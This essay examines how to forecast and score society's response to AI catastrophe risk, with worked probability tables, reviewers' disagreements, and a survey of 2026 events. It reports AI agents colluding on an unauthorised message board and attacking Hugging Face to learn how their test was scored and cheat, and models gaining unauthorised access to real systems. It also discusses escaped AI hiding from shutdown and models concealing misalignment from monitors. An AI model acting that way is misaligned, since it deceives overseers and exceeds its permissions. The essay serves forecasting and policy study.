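In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) gives an unusually full account of the response he expected. He thought dangerous systems would arrive in a world already full of capable AI, some of it built for cyber defence. People would use these systems to keep a rogue one in check, much as rivals and institutions restrain China or Amazon. If a system still got out of hand, governments could cut off its computing power by using the US Navy to stop chip shipments or missiles to destroy the data centres. He could also imagine a frightening warning shot leading to a moratorium, during which narrower AI systems would help researchers solve alignment.

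Aschenbrenner believed governments would do such things because he thought society was already far too cautious about new technology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects. No country deliberately infected volunteers to test vaccines in 2020, although he thought doing so could have given a country its vaccine six months earlier and a huge competitive advantage. He was therefore assuming a response close to the top of the response scale.

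Some of Carlsmith's replies to him dispute this prediction. Carlsmith argued that a worldwide moratorium would require a great deal of coordination. The warning shot would have to be frightening enough to stop a very profitable industry, but come from a system too weak to succeed, and he suspected that few systems would meet both conditions. The people who controlled computing power might be unsure that anything was wrong or find intervening too costly. Carlsmith granted that people are often cautious about technology, but noted that they had allowed gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

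Other replies accept the response but question how much it would help. Training uses far more computing power than running the finished system, so a system that has already escaped might need only a small share of the world's chips. It could also anticipate the missiles and hide. A balance of power among AI systems would not necessarily protect people either. Carlsmith pointed out that no single human has taken over the world, yet chimpanzees have very little say in it. He regarded most attempts to restrain misaligned systems without solving alignment as a "temporary fix".

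Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith also meant different things by disempowerment. Aschenbrenner mostly counted only catastrophic cases. He expected people to stop any AI with terrible goals, so any takeovers would mostly involve systems whose goals were slightly wrong, such as an AI that maximises GDP, properly understood, but neglects opera. He compared the typical result to the wrong political party winning an election. Carlsmith thought that a system pursuing GDP without limit would probably break the link between GDP and human welfare, and that in most takeovers people would have wanted to stop the AI but failed.

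So Aschenbrenner's 20% and Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 are partly probabilities of different events. Aschenbrenner wrote that if he had counted the milder takeovers under premise 5, he would have given a lower probability to premise 6, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He gave that premise 50%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. Multiplying each person's probabilities for the two premises removes some of the confusion about definitions and gives 10% for Aschenbrenner and 38% for Carlsmith. The gap widens because Aschenbrenner also thought that an AI might have better values than people do.

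Garfinkel's 30% is harder to interpret because he gave no separate reason for it. His main disagreement with Carlsmith was over an earlier step, premise 3, the difficulty of making safe systems that people would still want to use, to which he gave 15%. He noted that trousers with gunpowder in the pockets would explode, but that no normal way of making trousers ends in an explosion, and he thought it was an open question whether killing everyone was a natural way for AI to fail. His 30% therefore applies to a world that he considered unlikely.

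He was also unsure whether it would count if AI systems took away human power gradually, or if they ruled as a benign dictator might, leaving ordinary people as free as they are today. Carlsmith replied that people who could still direct plenty of resources as they wished would not have lost power in the relevant sense. But he would include a future in which nobody persecuted humans but they lacked the resources to pursue their aims, especially on a cosmic scale. Carlsmith was more hopeful that people would notice a gradual loss of power and coordinate to stop it. He put most weight on scenarios in which some AI systems gain a decisive advantage, or in which misaligned systems gain power all over the world within about five years. A forecaster who imagines a fifty-year decline is assuming that society has ten times as long to respond.

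The pessimists' reasons are more directly about society. Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots, that there were many ways these could fail to arrive, and that civilisation's response would be inadequate. Soares expected people to be so incompetent that they would probably fail even if alignment turned out not to be very hard, and he did not think they would respond adequately to any warning shots. Lifland's 80% partly reflects his concern that every developer has to behave well, not just the first few. Neel Nanda, another reviewer, gave premise 5 a probability of 64% and suggested making warning shots a separate variable, which would have made the others' answers easier to compare.

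### Three sources of disagreement

The reviewers could disagree about what society will do, how much a given response helps, or what counts as success. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagreed about all three, but neither said how much each disagreement contributes to the gap between their estimates.

Their probabilities cannot settle this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the only possible responses are a moratorium, which leaves a 5% risk of disempowerment, and nothing, which leaves 50%. Someone who thinks a moratorium is 22% likely will put the risk at 40%, as Carlsmith did for premise 5, and someone who thinks it is 67% likely will get Aschenbrenner's 20%. These two people disagree only about politics. But the second person could also get 20% while disagreeing only about AI, if they agreed that a moratorium is 22% likely but thought that doing nothing left a 24% risk.

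Two people who both estimated 20%, but for different reasons, would respond differently to the same news. If governments rejected a moratorium, the person who had been optimistic about politics would raise their estimate to 50%, while the person who had been optimistic about AI would raise theirs only to 24%. Someone who had seen only the original 20% could not have predicted whose estimate would rise more.

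Readers cannot separate the three sources using the published figures for Garfinkel and the superforecasters. Lifland's argument about the number of developers could mean that society will fail to restrain them all, or that restraining most of them would not help much. Soares's reasons are mostly about what society will do, but his single estimate of 95% also covers how capable the systems are and whether the result would be a catastrophe. It would be wrong to read any of these numbers as one minus the probability of an adequate response.

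### Converting responses into a total risk

Forecasters who have answered separately about responses and remaining risks can avoid this problem. To find the total risk at a given capability level, multiply the probability of each response by the risk that would remain under it, then add the results:

total risk = P(R₁) × r(C, R₁) + P(R₂) × r(C, R₂) + …

The responses have to cover every possibility without overlapping, so the probabilities must be for exactly a weak response, exactly a medium one and so on. Here is the invented example at level 3, with the original chances of each response:

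| Response | Chance of exactly this response | Remaining risk | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 5.00% |
| Weak | 30% | 25% | 7.50% |
| Medium | 50% | 5% | 2.50% |
| Strong | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Total | 100% | | 15.05% |

The calculation does not use the tolerated risk. A forecaster who tolerates a 1% risk still gives a 10% probability of an adequate response, and one who tolerates 5% still gives 60%, but both face a total risk of about 15%.

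In this example, most inadequate responses are not followed by a catastrophe. Treating every inadequate response as a catastrophe is a common mistake, and here it would turn the same forecast into a 90% risk for the first person and a 40% risk for the second.

If a forecaster has published only a probability of adequacy, a, and a tolerated risk, T, we can still put bounds on the total risk. It must be more than (1 − a) × T, because every inadequate response leaves a risk above T. It can be at most (1 − a) + a × T, because an adequate response leaves a risk of at most T and an inadequate one could leave as much as 100%. With a 10% probability of adequacy and a tolerated risk of 1%, the total is between 0.9% and 90.1%. With a 60% probability and a tolerated risk of 5%, it is between 2% and 43%. These ranges are too wide to be useful, which is a good reason to ask forecasters for the remaining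 risks as well.

### Finding where two forecasters differ

The method can also separate the sources of a disagreement. Suppose the forecaster in the example is called Ruth, and a second forecaster, Omar, trusts governments less than she does but thinks AI is less dangerous. He gives a 40% chance of no response, 40% of a weak one, 20% of a medium one and no chance of a strong one. He puts the risk under these responses at 20%, 10%, 2% and 0.2%, respectively. His total is 12.4%, fairly close to Ruth's 15%.

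At a tolerated risk of 5%, though, Omar gives only a 20% probability of an adequate response, while Ruth gives 60%. Anyone who compared those two figures would take Omar for the pessimist, although he expects less risk overall. Combining one forecaster's response probabilities with the other's remaining risks shows what is happening:

| | Ruth's remaining risks | Omar's remaining risks |
|---|---|---|
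| Ruth's response probabilities | 15% | 6% |
| Omar's response probabilities | 31% | 12% |

Ruth's estimate would double to 31% if Omar convinced her only about politics, and fall to 6% if he convinced her only about AI. Their totals are close because these two large disagreements nearly cancel out. If they had held an adversarial discussion only to bring their totals together, they would have had almost nothing to discuss.

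### Kokotajlo's figures for Plan A

Kokotajlo's recent statements nearly fill two rows of such a table. His team estimates for *AI 2040* that something like Plan A has a 5–20% chance of happening and would leave about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He also says in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people.

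"More likely than not" means anything above 50%. If the risk is 15% with Plan A and 50% without it, the total risk is 48% when the plan has a 5% chance of happening and 43% when it has a 20% chance. If the risk without the plan is 80%, the totals are 77% and 67%. The total therefore depends less on Plan A's chance of happening than on the risk without it, which Kokotajlo leaves vague. The calculation is rough, partly because his 15% refers to catastrophe in general and his "more likely than not" refers only to AI turning on people.

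It also leaves out everything between Plan A and current conditions. In the same interview, Kokotajlo recommends smaller measures, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and making companies use perhaps 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Since Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, he expects slowing the United States would slow China too. An American law of that kind seems much more likely than a full treaty. If it removed even a third of the risk, it could lower total risk by more than Plan A does, because it would apply in more possible futures.

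Still, the fall from over 50% to 15% shows that Kokotajlo thinks a strong enough response would remove most of the danger, which could not be inferred from his old 95%. Much of his pessimism today is about whether society will make that response. But if he thought politics were the only obstacle, his estimate of the risk under Plan A would be much lower than 15%.

### When the danger affects the response

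The method has a weakness, because governments do not choose their responses at random. Take the earlier example of AI that is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, with a risk of 1% or 20% that a strong response would halve. Averaged over both cases, doing nothing leaves 10.5% and a strong response leaves 5.25%. If the chance of a strong response is 42.5%, the method gives a total of 8.3%. Whether that is right depends on when the strong responses happen:

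| When governments respond strongly | Total from the method | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| 42.5% of the time in both cases | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 5% of the time if AI is easy to control, 80% if it is hard | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| 80% of the time if AI is easy to control, 5% if it is hard | 8.3% | 10% |

In the second row, governments reserve their efforts for the cases that need them, so the true risk is lower than the method suggests. In the third row, they direct their efforts at the easy cases.

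The right way to judge a response's adequacy is to estimate the risk that would remain after it if governments chose responses at random. Calculating the total risk exactly, however, requires the remaining risk in the cases where governments would actually choose each response. The safest way to get both is to estimate the chance that AI is hard to control, ask for response probabilities and remaining risks separately for the easy and hard cases, and combine the cases at the end. This doubles the number of questions, and using more than two levels of difficulty would add still more.

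Carlsmith's chain of premises does part of this, since anyone estimating premises 4 and 5 is already assuming that safe systems are much harder to build. But "much harder" could mean two more years of research or fifty.

The reviewers disagree about which way the connection runs. Aschenbrenner thought that the worse an AI's goals were, the harder people would fight it, which is the pattern in the second row. Kokotajlo worries about what he calls hidden failures, which misaligned systems conceal until it is too late. In that case, the most dangerous systems might cause the least alarm, as in the third row. The disagreement is partly about whether AI systems can keep up a long deception, and Aschenbrenner said research on this could change his estimate substantially.

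He also asked how much of the risk comes from problems that a few more decades of technical work would solve, and how much from unlikely disasters that nobody can do much about. Carlsmith agreed that this was important but considered it outside the scope of his report. If most of the risk comes from such disasters, the remaining risk is nearly the same at every step of the response scale, and two forecasters could disagree completely about what governments will do and still reach the same total.

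## Checking response forecasts against events

Forecasts of how society will respond to AI risk are easier to check than estimates of how much risk will remain, because people can see whether Congress passed a law or a company stopped a training run but can't observe the remaining risk. Two people made such forecasts well before 2026, and that year's AI incidents were an early test of both.

### Barnett's and Soares's forecasts

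In late 2023, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI progress, argued that many stories about AI catastrophe wrongly assume an inattentive society. In one of these stories, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, a model tries to escape from its data centre, and the public forgets each incident as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected that people would react more strongly to harm from a new, poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year. Barnett thought events had since strengthened this objection. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, prominent scientists had signed a statement about extinction risk, and Congress had held hearings, all before AI had done much harm.

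Barnett therefore expected substantial regulation by default, becoming stricter as AI became more capable. He gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Regulators might require developers to test a model in a simulation, question it after altering its weights, or use a second model as a lie detector. He also wrote a question about this for the prediction market Manifold. As of early December 2026, no federal law required such tests, but his forecast has eight years left to run.

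Soares had been much less hopeful a year earlier, citing the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022). In 2021 he had advised people to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He reasoned that if governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, they would not manage to restrain AI. He thought AI would be harder to restrain because enormous economic forces favour rushing ahead with it, whereas only a few researchers wanted to do the dangerous biology, often with public money. By late 2022 there was no ban, and the US government was still funding the research.

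Some readers thought Soares was drawing too much from one case. One pointed out that governments had acted firmly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had also acted firmly on the Y2K computer bug and asteroid tracking before any disaster occurred. Another reader defended Soares by arguing that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government that did as well on AI as it had on Y2K would still fail. This reader was setting a higher threshold for an adequate response, and so could accept all the critic's examples without becoming more optimistic.

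Later events have weakened some of each forecaster's evidence. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which shows how easily a response can disappear. In May 2025 he ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, so the pandemic eventually led to part of the response that Soares had thought out of reach. But the suspension came five years after the pandemic began and was not a worldwide ban.

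Barnett and Soares could both turn out to be right. In the invented example, there is a 90% chance of at least a weak response at level 3, but only a 10% chance of the strong response needed to keep the risk below 1%, so forecasts that regulation will come and that it will not be enough would both usually be right. Barnett himself acknowledged that governments might act aggressively but design their rules badly. He also thought alignment might be too difficult for any normal amount of regulation to make much difference, though he saw no strong evidence for that. When he asked a sceptic, Oliver Habryka, which policies would never be adopted, Habryka named tests that a deceptive model could not fool. Barnett was not sure whether this meant tests that caught every deception or tests that caught the most dangerous kinds most of the time. A law could easily satisfy Barnett's forecast and still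 fall short of Habryka's standard.

### The incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them began to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents' most common reason was to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

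Other developers then found similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during tests. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. Meta also disclosed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth case to the three from July. In all four, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

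These incidents were warning shots in Carlsmith's sense, because people contained them and they gave evidence of a larger danger, but people disagreed about what that danger was. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) quotes a critic's complaint that the company had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. The diagnosis matters because engineers can fix a faulty setup quickly, but an adequate response has to include much more if the models will do harm to finish a task.

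### What people did about them

The first response was to investigate. A team from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The team published its report in late August and took no payment from OpenAI. Its agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would be enough. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of similar incidents and found no others as serious as the first four.

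Companies also restricted themselves. OpenAI began a two-week pause in some of its training on 20 July. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken further unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One of Soares's readers had suggested in 2022 that a warning shot might persuade the leading laboratories to slow down even if governments did nothing, and these measures are a small step in that direction.

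The White House chose a voluntary approach. Mascellino reports that the accord six companies signed on 29 September calls for each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole arrangement. The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

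On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the companies added deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord remains nonbinding.

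California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The attorneys general of eight other states had sued the company on 14 October, but over harm to people who used ChatGPT, so their suits don't count as responses to the attack. A lawsuit may eventually force a company to change, but it restricts nothing until a court rules or the parties settle.

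Congress was slower. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that members were far from a consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By 4 December there were three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three in detail.

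Countries made even less progress together. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused despite progress at a summit with President Xi. On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed an international compact to keep humans in control of AI, which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency.

So far, events have not matched the story in which people forget AI incidents as quickly as they would an oil spill. Four months after the attack, a state was suing over it and the White House was setting deadlines for auditors. But almost all the restrictions on developers were voluntary, which is closer to what Soares expected.

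His claim is also hard to test because it concerns what a warning shot changes, and some of these responses might have happened without one. For example, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version of one of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, ten days after the end of the period that the outside investigators studied, and had probably been working on it for longer than that.

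### One record, four verdicts

Whether this response was adequate depends on which of the four candidate meanings a forecaster uses, and on how strictly they apply it.

| Candidate meaning | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Partly met: OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks | Not met: no halt to frontier development |
| Slower deployment | Partly met: developers restricted some internal uses | Not met: capability progress did not slow |
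| Better alignment research | Met: companies and outside groups put a lot of work into studying the failures | Not met: no convincing evidence that the next systems will be safe |
| International restraint | Not met: Britain has only proposed a compact | Not met: no cap on capability or computing power |

The loose definitions of adequacy lead to different verdicts on 2026. A forecaster who had defined it as more work on alignment could count the year as a success, while one who had defined it as international restraint would have to count it as a failure. The strict definitions all lead to the same verdict. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before suggests movement away from slower deployment.

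The response scale from the worked question also gives a low score, because the lowest step above "none" requires a federal law on reporting incidents and no such law existed. The three bills would reach different steps if Congress passed them. The FRONTIER Act includes incident reporting and independent audits but no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably count as weak. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing a model but not before using it internally, so the licence requirement alone would not count as medium. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to medium. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external use, and the Commerce Department could limit how fast capabilities grow.

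The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is timing. Hashim and colleagues note that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but that most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If capability doubles every eight months, systems will by then be about 5 times as capable as when the bill passed, or about 23 times as capable if it doubles every four months.

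A score of "none" may also be too harsh. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that officials already have some informal say over releases. A scale that counts only laws misses this. But a president can abandon an informal practice even more easily than an executive order, so it should not score as highly as a law. It is probably best to record informal and voluntary measures in a separate column.

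### What a quiet year can show

None of these incidents caused a catastrophe. It is tempting to conclude that the response was adequate, or that safeguards were good enough already. But even a poor response usually avoids a catastrophe in any one year. Suppose an adequate response leaves a 1% risk each year and an inadequate one leaves 10%, and that someone thinks the two are equally likely to be in place. After a year without a catastrophe, their probability that the response is adequate should rise from 50% to about 52%:

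0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 0.524

At this rate, it would take 31 years without an event to reach 95%, provided capability stayed the same throughout. At the present pace of AI, the systems would change long before then, so the early years would be little evidence about the later ones.

A year can also seem to have had fewer incidents than it did. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August because its first search missed some of the transcripts. Anyone who checked the record in the spring would have seen nothing wrong. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack.

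Incidents provide better evidence about whether safeguards are adequate than quiet years do, provided that people investigate why the damage stayed small. Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face seem to have been trying to get a better score on a test. If as many capable agents had been trying to cause lasting harm, the same safeguards might have allowed a far worse result. But OpenAI might also have stopped a more dangerous attack sooner. The investigation could not resolve this because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its scope.

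METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report is the clearest example of the difference between low risk and an adequate response. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. Their best guess was that the company was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

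In the invented example, this is like being at level 1, where the risk stays within a 1% limit even with no response. Almost any response is adequate there, so the risk would be low whether a safety team had spent a year on excellent monitoring or done nothing. The low risk therefore provides very little evidence about what will happen at level 2.

The structure of the risk report supports this reading. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. The report also concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting nearly everything a model does is very unlikely, but that if it did exist, people would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. The reassurance therefore comes mostly from the belief that the danger is absent. The report lists as one of its limitations that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly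 as models grow.

The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only small changes in response to the company's comments. METR's November review, based on much more access, reached a similar verdict on automated research, but both reviews concerned models that were already several months old.

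### Judging a response against future systems

The opposite mistake is to call a response inadequate because it would fail against systems that do not exist yet. Outside auditors would probably not stop a superintelligent system that tried to deceive them, but they may still be useful against the models of 2026, which often leave plenty of evidence in their transcripts. In the invented example, a medium response is adequate at level 2 but not at level 3, and its failure at level 3 is no reason to call it inadequate at level 2.

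It is a mistake for forecasters to count a measure as a failure because a critic can imagine a system capable enough to defeat it. Critics can do this for almost any measure short of a permanent halt, so the forecasters' record would show society failing at every capability level, including those where people kept the risk low. Forecasters would also lose the chance to learn which measures worked.

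Much of the argument about particular companies has this form. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good to anyone who believes the problems are difficult but its methods could solve them. If the problems are much harder than that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone". Two people could agree on everything the company has done and still reach opposite verdicts because one is thinking of next year's models and the other of superintelligence.

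Still, people who worry about future systems often have a reasonable concern that a response that is adequate today may stop being adequate before anyone can replace it. Suppose the present response would remain adequate until systems were 8 times as capable as they are now. If capabilities double every eight months, society has two years, which is enough time for a replacement that takes 18 months. If they double every four months, society has only one year and would then spend six months without an adequate response. In that case, the fair criticism would be that society started on the replacement too late. A forecaster should record whether the response is adequate now separately from whether a replacement is on the way.

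Political campaigns often take longer than 18 months. One of Soares's readers, who had worked on improving institutions, wrote that activists normally expect to spend 6 to 10 years on a significant law and fail several times along the way. An eight-year campaign, for example, helped persuade Congress to let Medicare negotiate drug prices. The reader thought Soares had given up on governments too early, which may be fair for pandemics, where the danger changes slowly. But an eight-year campaign on AI would produce a law for systems that nobody could have described when the campaign began.

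### A checking procedure

To avoid both mistakes, a forecaster can check the record in four steps.

1. Record the capability level at the time, along with the date and the measure used.
2. Score the actions then in force against the response scale, and list voluntary measures and proposals separately.
3. Estimate the remaining risk at that level, without using the score from step 2 as a substitute.
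4. Repeat the check whenever systems reach the next capability level.

Kinniment and colleagues found that the first step is becoming harder, so the forecaster should record a range and be ready to revise it. A forecaster who checked in July, for example, would have missed the early warning threshold that METR later thought Anthropic's models might have crossed.

It helps to have different people carry out the second and third steps, because someone who has just recorded several impressive new laws may assume that the risk has fallen, and someone who thinks the risk is high may dismiss the laws. The people estimating risk should also ask what would have happened without the response. If the outcome would have been much the same, as METR's October review suggests for the July models, the low risk is no evidence that the response would work at a higher level.

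A first entry, for early December 2026, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before; the company says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research |
| Response in force | None on the worked question's scale |
| Voluntary measures | White House accord, outside investigations, limits on internet access during tests |
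| Proposals | Three federal bills, British compact |
| Remaining risk | "Low" for Anthropic's July models, with no figure |

The most obvious fault in this entry is that its rows refer to different times. The response was in force in December, but the risk estimate covers models from July. If capability doubled every four months, it would have more than doubled in between. The entry also takes its capability and risk figures from one company, although the worst incident happened at another. Finally, it gives the risk as "low" without a number or a period, so nobody can compare it with a tolerated risk.

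The procedure also lets people score the probabilities in a forecast. Two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, disagreed about level 3. Ruth gave a 90% chance of at least a weak response, 60% of at least a medium one and 10% of a strong one, while Omar gave 60%, 20% and 0%. A simple way to score them is to take the difference between each probability and what happened (1 if the response was at least that strong, 0 if not), square each difference and add the squares. Lower scores are better.

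| What happens | Ruth's score | Omar's score |
|---|---|---|
| A weak response | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| A medium response | 0.18 | 0.80 |

If the response is weak, Omar's political forecast was closer than Ruth's. That is no evidence for or against his belief that AI is less dangerous than she thinks, and a single result is only weak evidence about his political judgement. The same person may also forecast well at one capability level and badly at the next, which is another reason to repeat the check.

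### Preparedness scores and the pandemic

Countries that score well on a response scale can still fare badly in a real crisis, as Covid-19 showed. In October 2019, a few months before the pandemic, researchers published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent and handle epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain came second. Both then had very high death tolls. New Zealand, which came 35th, had very few deaths in the first two years.

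The index measured things like laboratories, plans and laws, which are much easier to score in advance than whether leaders will use them. New Zealand had other advantages too, such as being a remote group of islands. The scores were still somewhat informative about countries in general, though very misleading about the top-ranked one. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for differences in age and for unreported deaths, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality.

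The index's publishers had also warned that no country was fully prepared. A country can rank first and still fall short of what a particular disease requires. Similarly, a government that passes the world's strictest AI law may still be below the adequacy threshold.

Forecasters with a good record on the response may not be more reliable on the remaining risk. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested something similar by comparing short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament on existential risk with what had happened. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and participants who had been more accurate in the short term did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore gave no reason to prefer either the optimists' or the pessimists' estimates of extinction risk.

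Both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Forecasters who expect a capability much too late will also overestimate how long society has to prepare for it, which is another reason to tie each check to the capability rather than to a date.
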